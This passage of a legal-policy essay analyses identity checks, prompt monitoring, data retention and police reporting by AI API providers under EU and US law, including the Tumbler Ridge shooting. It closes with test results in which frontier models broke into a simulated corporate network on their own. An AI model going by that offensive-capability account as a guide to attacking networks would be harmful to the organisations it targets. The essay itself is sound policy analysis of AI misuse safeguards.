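Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a restricted feature often won't have such an effect, but a freelance developer who loses the tool she earns her living with has a reasonable claim. A provider that relies on the exception for consent or contract must still let her contest the decision and have a person intervene. Anthropic offers a review by its staff. OpenAI's rule that nobody may manually override a result, or explain it further, is much harder to defend. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data.

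A provider can also break the GDPR by checking its users too little. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way to keep children out. The decision concerned age checks on a consumer service, so it gives little support for passport checks on API customers.

### Content monitoring

A provider that acts as a processor relies on the customer's legal basis. If it is a controller for safety monitoring, it needs its own legal basis, which will normally be legitimate interests. Preventing cyberattacks is a strong interest, and Article 6(1)(f) also counts the interests of third parties, such as a hospital that an attacker is targeting.

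Necessity is harder to show than it was in June 2026 because customer-held monitoring is now available. The provider must use the least intrusive method that works, so if customer-held monitoring works nearly as well, the provider cannot easily claim that it needs its own copy of the data. Anthropic should also have evidence to justify exempting some businesses from storage and not others, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate compliance.

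The same duty applies to how long data is stored. Keeping flagged content for up to two years may be justified for a serious attack, but much less so for a false alarm that a reviewer dismissed the next day. OpenAI's Safety Retention, which keeps only flagged content, is closer to the minimisation rule than keeping everything.

The most serious obstacle to monitoring prompts is Article 9 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Prompts often contain such data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. The provider cannot rely on consent, because it has no contact with most of the people mentioned in prompts. The exception for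 substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company's own safety policy is not enough.

Providers could plausibly rely on *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court allowed search engines to apply the prohibition on processing sensitive data only when someone asked them to remove a result, because they could not screen every page first. An AI API provider that scans for malicious software is likewise not looking for medical diagnoses. But it can avoid storing them, as it does under zero data retention, so its claim that it has no alternative is weaker than a search engine's.

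Safety signals cause far fewer difficulties. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. An alert that gives only a category, a severity and a hospital's account number may therefore contain no personal data for the provider. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) points out that this helps only an independent recipient, because coded data remains personal for the controller and its processors. A provider that claims to be only a processor therefore cannot use this argument.

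Article 22, which covers automated decisions, matters less here because it protects only individuals, and most alerts lead to action against a company. It could apply when a provider uses an end-user identifier to block one person. A permanent automated ban might count as a significant effect, which Article 22 requires, but switching a flagged request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did at launch, hardly does.

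### What a statute changes

If the EU or a member state ordered AI API providers to check identities or keep certain records, the legislature would do much of the reasoning that providers now have to do themselves. An order from a US authority would not have this effect.

| | Company's own choice | EU or member-state statute | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Usually legitimate interests | Legal obligation | Another basis, such as legitimate interests |
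| Who weighs safety against privacy | The provider | The legislature, subject to review by the courts | The provider |
| Right to object under Article 21 | Yes | No | Yes, if the basis is legitimate interests |
| Health data in prompts | Few exceptions fit | Possible under Article 9(2)(g), with safeguards | The order creates no exception |
| Processor going beyond its instructions | Risks becoming a controller | Permitted as far as the law requires | The order creates no permission |

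A statute would have to be reasonably precise to serve as the legal basis for identity checks. Under the AI Act, developers can choose their own safety measures, so a provider that chose passport checks could hardly claim that the Act required them. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the law must also pursue a public interest and be proportionate to it, and the Court of Justice has struck down several laws that made telephone companies store everyone's data.

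Under Article 6(3), foreign orders do not count as legal obligations, because the obligation must be laid down in EU law or the law of a member state that applies to the company. Without this limit, any government could override Europeans' data-protection rights by passing a law. Suppose the US Commerce Department repeated its order of June 2026 and Anthropic responded by asking a German programmer for proof of citizenship. Anthropic could not rely on the order as a legal obligation under the GDPR. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties, but it would have to weigh that interest against the programmer's rights. European regulators have accepted this as a possible argument since 2014. Anthropic avoided the problem with the original order by switching both models off for everyone.

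Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a court judgment or official decision from outside the EU that demands personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although the company may still find another lawful ground for the transfer. In the *New York Times* case, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs even where privacy laws required deletion. OpenAI could not treat that order as a legal obligation that suspended European users' right to deletion. It could more plausibly use the separate exception for data that a company needs to defend legal claims, but that exception covers only what the claims require.

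### A German hospital and a US model

Suppose a hospital in Germany buys software that drafts discharge letters. Its doctors paste in their notes, and the supplier's server sends them to a US AI provider, which stores them for 30 days to check for misuse of its API. At 400 notes a day, the provider would hold about 12,000 notes at any time.

The hospital is the controller, the supplier is its processor, and the provider is the supplier's sub-processor. Article 9(2)(h) allows the hospital to use health data for treatment, which includes drafting the letter. It does not obviously allow the provider, an American company, to search that data for people who misuse its model.

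Most notes would never reach a human reviewer, but some might. For example, a note about a laboratory worker infected with a dangerous bacterium could set off a biology classifier. Zero data retention does not remove the risk entirely, because OpenAI makes an exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse. A hospital should consider this exception before uploading photographs of children's injuries.

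German law adds conditions beyond the duty to bind suppliers to secrecy under section 203 of the criminal code. Section 393 of the fifth book of the social code allows health-care providers to process patients' data in the cloud only in the EU, in a few countries treated like member states, or in a country that the European Commission has found to protect data adequately. The body that processes the data must have an establishment in Germany, and the cloud service needs a C5 security attestation. Some states' hospital laws also restrict outside processing.

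For the United States, the Commission's finding covers only companies that have certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it, Philippe Latombe, then appealed. Under the GDPR alone, the hospital's suppliers could instead use the Commission's standard contract clauses together with an assessment of US surveillance law, but Section 393 does not allow this.

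| | Before the first note | While the service runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Assess the risks under Article 35, approve both suppliers, tell patients who receives their data, check German health law | Send only what the letter needs, answer patients' requests, report risky breaches to the regulator within 72 hours |
| Supplier | Sign an Article 28 contract, pass the same duties on to the provider, disclose the 30-day storage and its exceptions, bind staff to secrecy | Remove names where possible, pass on deletion requests, give the hospital a chance to object before changing providers |
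| Provider | State which monitoring it does for the customer and which for itself, find a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for the latter, put a valid transfer mechanism in place | Delete on time, restrict and log staff access, tell the supplier promptly about breaches |

The provider is most likely to fail at finding an Article 9 exception. If the supplier cannot get an answer, the hospital should not send identifiable notes under the standard 30-day setting. The Next Web made a similar point in August, calling storage by the provider "awkward to sign off under GDPR".

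The supplier could ask for storage in Europe. OpenAI offers it only to customers with zero data retention or one of its other special retention settings, so a supplier on the default setting would first need approval. OpenAI also charges 10 percent more for eligible models released since March 5, 2026. For supported models, OpenAI can then store and process the notes in Europe, but account data, usage statistics and billing information may still leave Europe. A US court might demand data that an American company controls, wherever the server is.

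Removing identifying details would help more than any of these contracts. The supplier could replace the patient's name with a code and the date of birth with an age, then restore the details when the draft letter comes back. If the provider could not realistically work out who the patient was, its own safety monitoring might fall outside the GDPR under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. Identifying details are hard to remove from doctors' notes, though, because a rare disease and a village name may be enough to identify someone.

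### Illinois and California

Illinois regulates face scans more strictly than the GDPR does in some respects. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and to obtain a written release, which may be electronic. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first.

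People can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act without proving harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since 2024 a person can generally recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. A provider that negligently scanned the faces of 10,000 Illinois residents without their written consent could owe $10 million. The Act exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, so a bank that scans customers' faces to identify them avoids this risk, but an AI API provider does not.

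California's Consumer Privacy Act relies mainly on notice, rights to see and delete data, and a right to limit some uses of sensitive data, with exceptions for security. It does not require a legal basis for each use of data. What the Act calls a "service provider" is much like a processor under the GDPR. The Act's regulations expressly allow a service provider to use a client's data to detect security incidents and protect against fraudulent or illegal activity, even if the contract does not mention this use. The use must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate, but the regulations largely settle the question that Article 28(10) of the GDPR leaves open in Europe.

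California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They do not cover access to an AI API, so a developer locked out by an automated check has a better claim in Germany than in California.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council, representing the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects that in February. Members of Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*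 (2026), so the final text could be quite different.

The important proposal for identity checks is a new exception to Article 9 for biometric verification. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, limits the exception to comparing a face with one claimed identity, which excludes searching a database for a match. Companies would have to prefer non-biometric methods where possible. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a draft from the same period would also require that the company be technically unable to read the decrypted biometric data and that the person be able to delete it at any time.

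Persona's current service for Anthropic would probably fail the condition on control, because Persona holds the selfie and Anthropic's staff can open it. A check that runs on the applicant's phone and sends only the result could pass. The October position keeps the exception and adds safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. If the final law keeps the condition on control, providers will have good reason to redesign their checks.

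The main proposal affecting monitoring is Article 88 bis, which would let a company treat developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. The Council's presidency moved the article out of the binding text in May. In June, it warned in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that a special rule for AI might prejudge a balancing test that companies and regulators should carry out case by case. Ireland took over the presidency in July and put the article back in September.

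The privacy group noyb thinks the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, which its founder, Max Schrems, calls "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). European Law Blog argues, more narrowly and convincingly, that the formal test would remain, including necessity and the balance with people's rights, but that the legislature would already have answered part of it for an enormous range of activities. It also notes that "operation" covers the prompts people send and any data about others in those prompts.

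Safety monitoring seems to be part of operating a model, so Article 88 bis would make it easier for a provider to show a legitimate interest. But few people doubt that preventing cyberattacks is legitimate, and the provider would still have to show that it needs 30 days of everyone's text. The article would not help with health data either. The Council has proposed a separate exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems by accident, but its drafts exclude data that users supply while the system is in use. Processing the 12,000 patient notes would therefore be as hard to justify as it is now.

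Other changes would matter less. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, and noyb's *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis v2* (2025) objected that a leaked draft went further than the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Council has kept the existing definition and would add an article on coded data that follows the judgment, which should make safety signals easier to design. The Council would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and require a report only when the risk to people is high. Its first draft had already left out the Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22 on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

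## What the state may compel providers to record, search and report

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies, so OpenAI can scan its customers' prompts without a warrant. If Congress ordered OpenAI to run the same scan, courts might treat it as a government search.

US and European courts have allowed governments to require companies to record who their customers are. They would be much less likely to accept a law that made AI API providers store everyone's prompts or search them for crimes. A law that requires providers to report what they have already found is easier to defend, and the US has one for child sexual abuse material.

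### Bank records and hotel registers

The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations made banks record their customers' identities, copy most cheques above $100 and keep most of these records for five years. Soon after Congress passed the Act, banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged it, arguing that a bank keeping records under orders was a government agent seizing its customers' papers. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping duties. It replied that the bank had been a party to every transaction it recorded, and that the government could see the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena.

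Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a depositor has no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records, even when the law requires the bank to keep them. Under this principle, known as the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. After these two cases, the government could order a bank to make a record and then collect it with a subpoena, without showing a judge probable cause. In 1978, Congress generally required federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, but that law covers financial institutions, not AI companies.

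A later case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), concerned a city law that required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep a register, and the Court left it standing. The Court added that police could use an administrative subpoena, a simple form that an officer can issue without probable cause, as long as the hotel could contest it first.

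These cases apply well to account data. A law requiring Anthropic to record the six-person company's legal name, its founders' passport numbers and its payment method would be much like the hotel register requirement. Officials could not demand the customer list under threat of immediate arrest, but a subpoena would probably be enough.

The government might try to avoid even that step by arguing that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, whose businesses it can inspect under looser rules. The Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A company whose model can break into computer networks would find it harder to claim the same. But the exception also depends on a history of government oversight, and AI has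 very little.

The bank cases are a poor analogy for prompts. The government's best argument is that the provider is a party to the exchange, because the customer sends it a prompt for processing much as a depositor gives a bank a cheque. But the Court in *Shultz* accepted the Act's rules on reporting foreign transactions partly because the information was "about commerce, not literature". Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs. The vote was six to three, so the Act would have lost if both had voted against it. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, imagined a law that made telephone companies record every call for federal agencies, and thought the Court would strike it down without hesitating.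 A duty to store every prompt would be closer to Douglas's example than to a duty to copy cheques.

### From phone locations to prompts

The Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained phone company records showing roughly where a robbery suspect had been over seven days. The Court held that police generally needed a warrant for such records, because they reveal far more than cheques do and a person carrying a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

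On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google search its Location History data for phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his movements with Google by switching on Location History. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons.

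Kagan compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers. A stored conversation with an AI model seems to belong on that list. Kagan was not ruling on AI, however, and a court could distinguish a person with a phone from a company that sends thousands of automated requests under a contract. But businesses also have Fourth Amendment rights, as in the hotel owners' case, and a federal appeals court had already required a warrant for the contents of emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010).

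The law on metadata is less certain. A daily count of the six-person company's requests resembles the dialled telephone numbers that the Court left unprotected in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A record of when and where one programmer used the model over several months is closer to location data. Gorsuch asked in *Chatrie* whether his colleagues meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial", but the majority did not overrule *Miller*, so a subpoena is probably still enough to obtain names and payment details.

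The Virginia police's method would also work on prompts. Without having a suspect, police could ask a provider for every account that had mentioned a certain hospital's patient-records server in the week before an attack. The results would include the hospital's own security testers. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid, and it left the usual exception for emergencies in place.

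Google says it can no longer run such searches of Location History, because in July 2025 it moved the data from its servers to users' devices. Customer-held storage protects prompts in a similar way, since a provider cannot hand over text it does not have. A law that made every provider keep its own copy would remove that protection. None of these American cases decides whether the government could impose such a duty, because they concern how police obtain existing records.

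### Compulsory identification in Europe

European courts have dealt more directly with laws that make companies store data about everyone. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), two brothers challenged a German law that required telephone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The European Court of Human Rights found by six votes to one that the law did not violate their right to private life. It considered the interference fairly limited, because the records did not show whom the brothers called or where they went, and German law restricted how authorities could obtain the records. The brothers pointed out that criminals could easily get a card in somebody else's name. The court accepted that some people would evade the rule but did not think this made it useless.

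The Court of Justice of the European Union sets different limits on mandatory storage for different types of data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that a state may require companies to store everyone's traffic and location data only when it faces a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time. The court allowed states to require storage of users' civil identity, meaning who they are and how to contact them, to fight crime in general, and storage of internet addresses to fight serious crime. A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, allowed mandatory storage of internet addresses to fight ordinary offences too, if companies keep the addresses so strictly apart from other data that nobody can use them to build a detailed picture of a person's life.

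The 2020 judgment matters for AI APIs, which are not telephone services, because it applied similar limits under the GDPR to companies that host online content. The EU court's 2015 ruling in *Schrems*, which is also relevant to prompts, held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life.

The table applies these rulings to an AI API by analogy.

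| Data | What US authorities would probably need to obtain it | When an EU state could probably order its storage for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address of the account holder | Subpoena | To fight crime in general |
| Internet addresses | Subpoena, though a long and detailed log is open to dispute | To fight serious crime, or ordinary crime if companies keep them strictly separate |
| Times and volume of use | The same | During a serious threat to national security |
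| Prompts and answers | Warrant | No ruling supports it |

The SIM card comparison is weak because one phone usually belongs to one person, while one API account can serve thousands. Requiring providers to identify only account holders would therefore intrude less on private life than the German law did, but it would also help the police less. Requiring customers to register every end user would help the police more. But if the provider stored those names with the prompts, a government could no longer rely on *Breyer*, because the German records did not include what people said.

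### Why a duty to scan is different

In 2013, AOL's email filter stopped a message from Walter Ackerman because the hash of one of its four images matched that of a known image of child sexual abuse. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that this was a government search. NCMEC is formally a private corporation, but Congress had given it special law-enforcement powers and paid up to 75 percent of its budget. The analyst had also viewed the email itself and three images that AOL's filter had not matched.

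The judges did not hold that AOL was a government agent. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a company that searches on its own initiative, and AOL ran its filter by choice. When the case returned to the Tenth Circuit in 2020, the court let prosecutors use the evidence against Ackerman anyway, because NCMEC had relied on the law in good faith.

The Tenth Circuit relied partly on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which bears more directly on a duty to scan. Federal regulations required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to run certain other tests. The government conceded that the compulsory tests made the railways its agents. The Supreme Court held that the optional tests also made them agents, because the government had encouraged and endorsed those tests. If Congress ordered Anthropic to search prompts for work on biological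 weapons, Anthropic would almost certainly be acting as the government's agent. Strong official pressure might have the same effect without a statute. A defendant could cite Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity, which it made to end the June 2026 order, as evidence of such pressure, though Anthropic had been scanning for its own reasons long before.

A search can be lawful even when a provider conducts it as a government agent. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the warrantless railway tests because they served rail safety and not criminal prosecution. *Patel* restates the condition that such a search must mainly serve a purpose other than ordinary crime control. Courts would therefore be more likely to uphold a law that required providers to block requests for nerve agents than one that required them to scan every prompt and send names to the FBI.

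Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider that actually knows of an apparent violation involving child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, but expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material. The largest providers can be fined up to $1 million for repeatedly and deliberately failing to report. OpenAI says that this law applies to it and other developers of frontier models. Most providers scan anyway, and courts have usually treated those scans as private rather than government searches. If Congress made scanning compulsory, defendants would have a strong new argument for excluding the results from evidence, which could make convictions harder to obtain.

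Police may also need a warrant to read the content that triggered an alert. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had looked at. Some other courts disagree, because a hash match shows with near certainty what the file contains. Their reasoning would not easily extend to a classifier that gives a prompt a 90 percent score for malicious software, since the score only estimates what the text means.

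EU law also makes compulsory scanning difficult. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security, with review by a court or an independent body. Searching the content of communications for ordinary crimes would be more intrusive.

### When a provider may give a prompt to the police

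A US provider that finds something alarming may not be free to report it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids certain companies to disclose the contents of customers' communications voluntarily. Its main exceptions allow disclosure when:

- the customer consents
- the provider needs to disclose the content to run its service or protect its own rights or property
- the provider is reporting child sexual abuse material to NCMEC
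- the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure to the government without delay

The emergency exception permits disclosure but never requires it. It would probably cover a plan to shut down a hospital's intensive-care systems that night, but it would not cover a plan to steal an online shop's customer list, however clear the evidence. To disclose that plan, the provider would have to rely on another exception or wait for the police to get a warrant.

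Congress wrote the Act for email and for companies that stored or processed other people's data on large computers. An AI API fits the second group fairly well, because the Act defines a "remote computing service" as one that offers the public computer storage or processing. But the Act protects customers' content only if the provider holds it solely to supply those services and may not access it for any other purpose. OpenAI's contract lets it use prompts to prevent abuse. A court might treat that use as part of running the service or as a separate purpose that takes the prompts outside the Act. The case for coverage is weaker for a consumer chatbot whose developer trains on conversations.

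OpenAI's position on child-abuse reports matters here because section 2258A takes its definition of a provider from the same body of law. A company that accepts the reporting duty will find it awkward to deny that it runs one of these services, although a court would still have to decide whether the Act protects a particular prompt. If the Act does not protect the prompt, the company may show it to the police whenever its contract and other privacy laws allow. A new reporting law for AI would need to resolve this question, or providers could be required to report under one statute and forbidden to disclose under another.

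### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. According to DW, she then went to a secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

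OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. People at OpenAI then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to contact the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral.

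Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the activity, some wanted to call the police, and OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so it has an interest in giving the harshest account. The article also relays OpenAI's reason for caution, that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person.

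The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company found her second account only after the police had released her name. It then gave that account to the police.

After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. It had also relaxed its criteria for referrals, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it were discovered today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of February 26, so OpenAI may have relaxed them before the shooting without reviewing earlier bans. A statement by British Columbia's premier, David Eby, implies that the changes came later. According to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account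 after ban* (2026), he said OpenAI had told his government that the police would have heard about the account if the changes had been in place before the killings.

Eby called for a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting, because he did not trust AI companies to set their own. Canadian privacy law already allowed a company to disclose personal information in a life-threatening emergency, but it left the decision to OpenAI.

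The case is better evidence for a duty to report than for a duty to monitor, since OpenAI's monitoring worked. Software flagged the account and people read the conversations, but the company decided not to tell the police, a decision it now says it would make differently. A report would have given the police eight months to act, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

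The threshold is the hardest part of such a law to write. The best-known American duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The patient in that case had made clear whom he intended to kill. A law for AI companies that required an identifiable victim might have missed the Tumbler Ridge account, but one that covered every violent scenario would also catch crime novelists and many unhappy teenagers. A reviewer at OpenAI also has only the text, while a therapist has usually met the patient several times. A workable rule could require prompt review by trained people and a report when they believe serious violence is likely, even without a named target. It would still produce false alarms and miss some cases.

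This was a consumer account, and an API would add another difficulty. If the same person had typed the same words into an app built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI would have known its customer, the app's developer, but perhaps known the user only by a hashed identifier. The developer would have had her email address and possibly her name. A duty to warn would therefore have to cover the developer too, or at least require it to respond quickly when the provider raised an alarm. If the developer had zero data retention, OpenAI's reviewers might have had no messages to read.

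### Reports that the customer may not know about

Banks report at a much lower threshold than OpenAI does. In general, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that prompt the report. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report.

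The ban on telling the customer about a report keeps criminals from hiding evidence, but it also prevents an honest customer from explaining. A bank customer who has sold a car for cash may never learn why the bank closed the account. Such mistakes would probably be more common with AI, because the meaning of a prompt depends so much on who sent it. Anyone who did not know the six-person company's business would have "reason to suspect" a large share of its traffic.

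A ban on telling customers would also conflict with Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs for customer-held monitoring, which alert the customer. A legislature that copied the banking rule would have to forbid these designs in reportable cases or allow alerts to the customer's security team but not to the suspect. The second option works when the customer is a bank with a dishonest employee, but not when the customer is itself the criminal. Delaying notice for a fixed period, say 90 days unless a judge extends it, would protect most investigations and still give innocent customers a chance to correct the record.

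US law lets the Treasury designate a bank as the government's agent for reporting purposes, and the Cato Institute fears that broad KYC rules could turn AI companies into government agents too. Designating an AI provider this way could harm the government's own cases, because it would strengthen a defendant's claim that the provider had carried out a warrantless search. The banks in *Shultz* avoided that problem because they were recording and reporting their own transactions, which is less intrusive than searching customers' conversations for signs of crime.

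### Anonymous use and free speech

Identity rules also raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects the right to speak anonymously and to receive information. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) involved something closer to an identity check. The Post Office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court struck down this requirement because people would hesitate to put their names to such a request.

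Someone who asks an AI model how to leave a violent husband or start a union may hesitate for similar reasons. The Cato Institute predicts that if security researchers, academics and journalists know that companies are logging their questions for possible government review, they will stop asking how attacks work or switch to foreign and open-weight models. The prediction is reasonable, though it is not a measured effect. In 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a law that made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments. The court found little sign that the law had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

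Supporters of identity checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3, although it burdens adults who have a right to see the material. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that checking age is an ordinary way to do so. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied a stricter test.

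*Paxton* gives the government a fairly good argument for checks on dangerous capabilities. Criminals have no right to a working tool for breaking into a hospital's systems, and vetting is an ordinary way to tell them apart from the hospital's security testers. The case gives much less support for demanding a passport from everyone who wants help with an essay, since the state may not bar any group from that help. The Texas law also requires proof of age, not identity, and forbids the companies that carry out the checks to keep identifying information, which a KYC law would normally require them to keep.

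The government could reply that KYC reveals a name only to a company, whereas Ohio wanted McIntyre's name on the leaflet for everyone to see. *Shultz* partly supports this reply. The ACLU feared that its bank's records would expose its members, but the Court called the claim premature because the government had not asked for the records. But *Lamont* shows that having to identify themselves can deter people even before anyone misuses the list.

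A legislature could reduce this burden for APIs by requiring providers to identify only the account holder. The six-person company has already given the provider its name and a bank card, so it has little anonymity to lose. The developers at the shops could remain pseudonymous to the provider, and a court could order the company to name one of them if there was good reason to suspect a crime.

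## The case for a legal duty, premise by premise

OpenAI and Anthropic already check some of their customers by choice. The argument for turning such checks into a legal duty has six premises:

1. Some AI models give real help towards grave harm.
2. People get that help mainly through services that a provider can close to them.
3. Knowing customers deters misuse or exposes it.
4. Milder measures do not suffice.
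5. The burdens are proportionate to the benefit.
6. Providers will not do enough voluntarily.

All six premises must hold for the same models and the same duty. A model that can break into a company's network supports the first premise but does not justify a passport check for someone who uses a weaker model to translate menus.

In an essay, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, divides the logic of KYC into eight premises and argues that most of them fail for AI. Its example is a company that wants to buy a model for its staff. Under a broad KYC law, the AI provider would ask how many accounts the company wanted, what share of them would be used for cybersecurity work and what that work was, and would keep the company's logs for at least 30 days. Cato accepts KYC for early access to the most capable systems, so it disagrees with supporters of a duty mostly about how many customers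 the duty should cover.

### Premise 1: some models give real help towards grave harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published strong evidence for this premise on December 1, 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network had protections such as single sign-on and a separate workstation for administrators, and no way in had been planted. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave each model a machine on the network but no login, and told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account for the research systems.

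GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against concluding that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. But Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that he thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations unaided.

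Tests on real software and hardware also show a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the most difficult class.

Sceptics can reply that criminals are doing most of their damage without such abilities. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers used no new vulnerabilities. Their tools looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, which does not require a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

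That is a fair description of recent attacks, but it does not refute the premise. A hospital can protect itself against password guessing by choosing better passwords, but even if it has followed the usual advice, it can do much less against a model that finds unknown weaknesses in its network.

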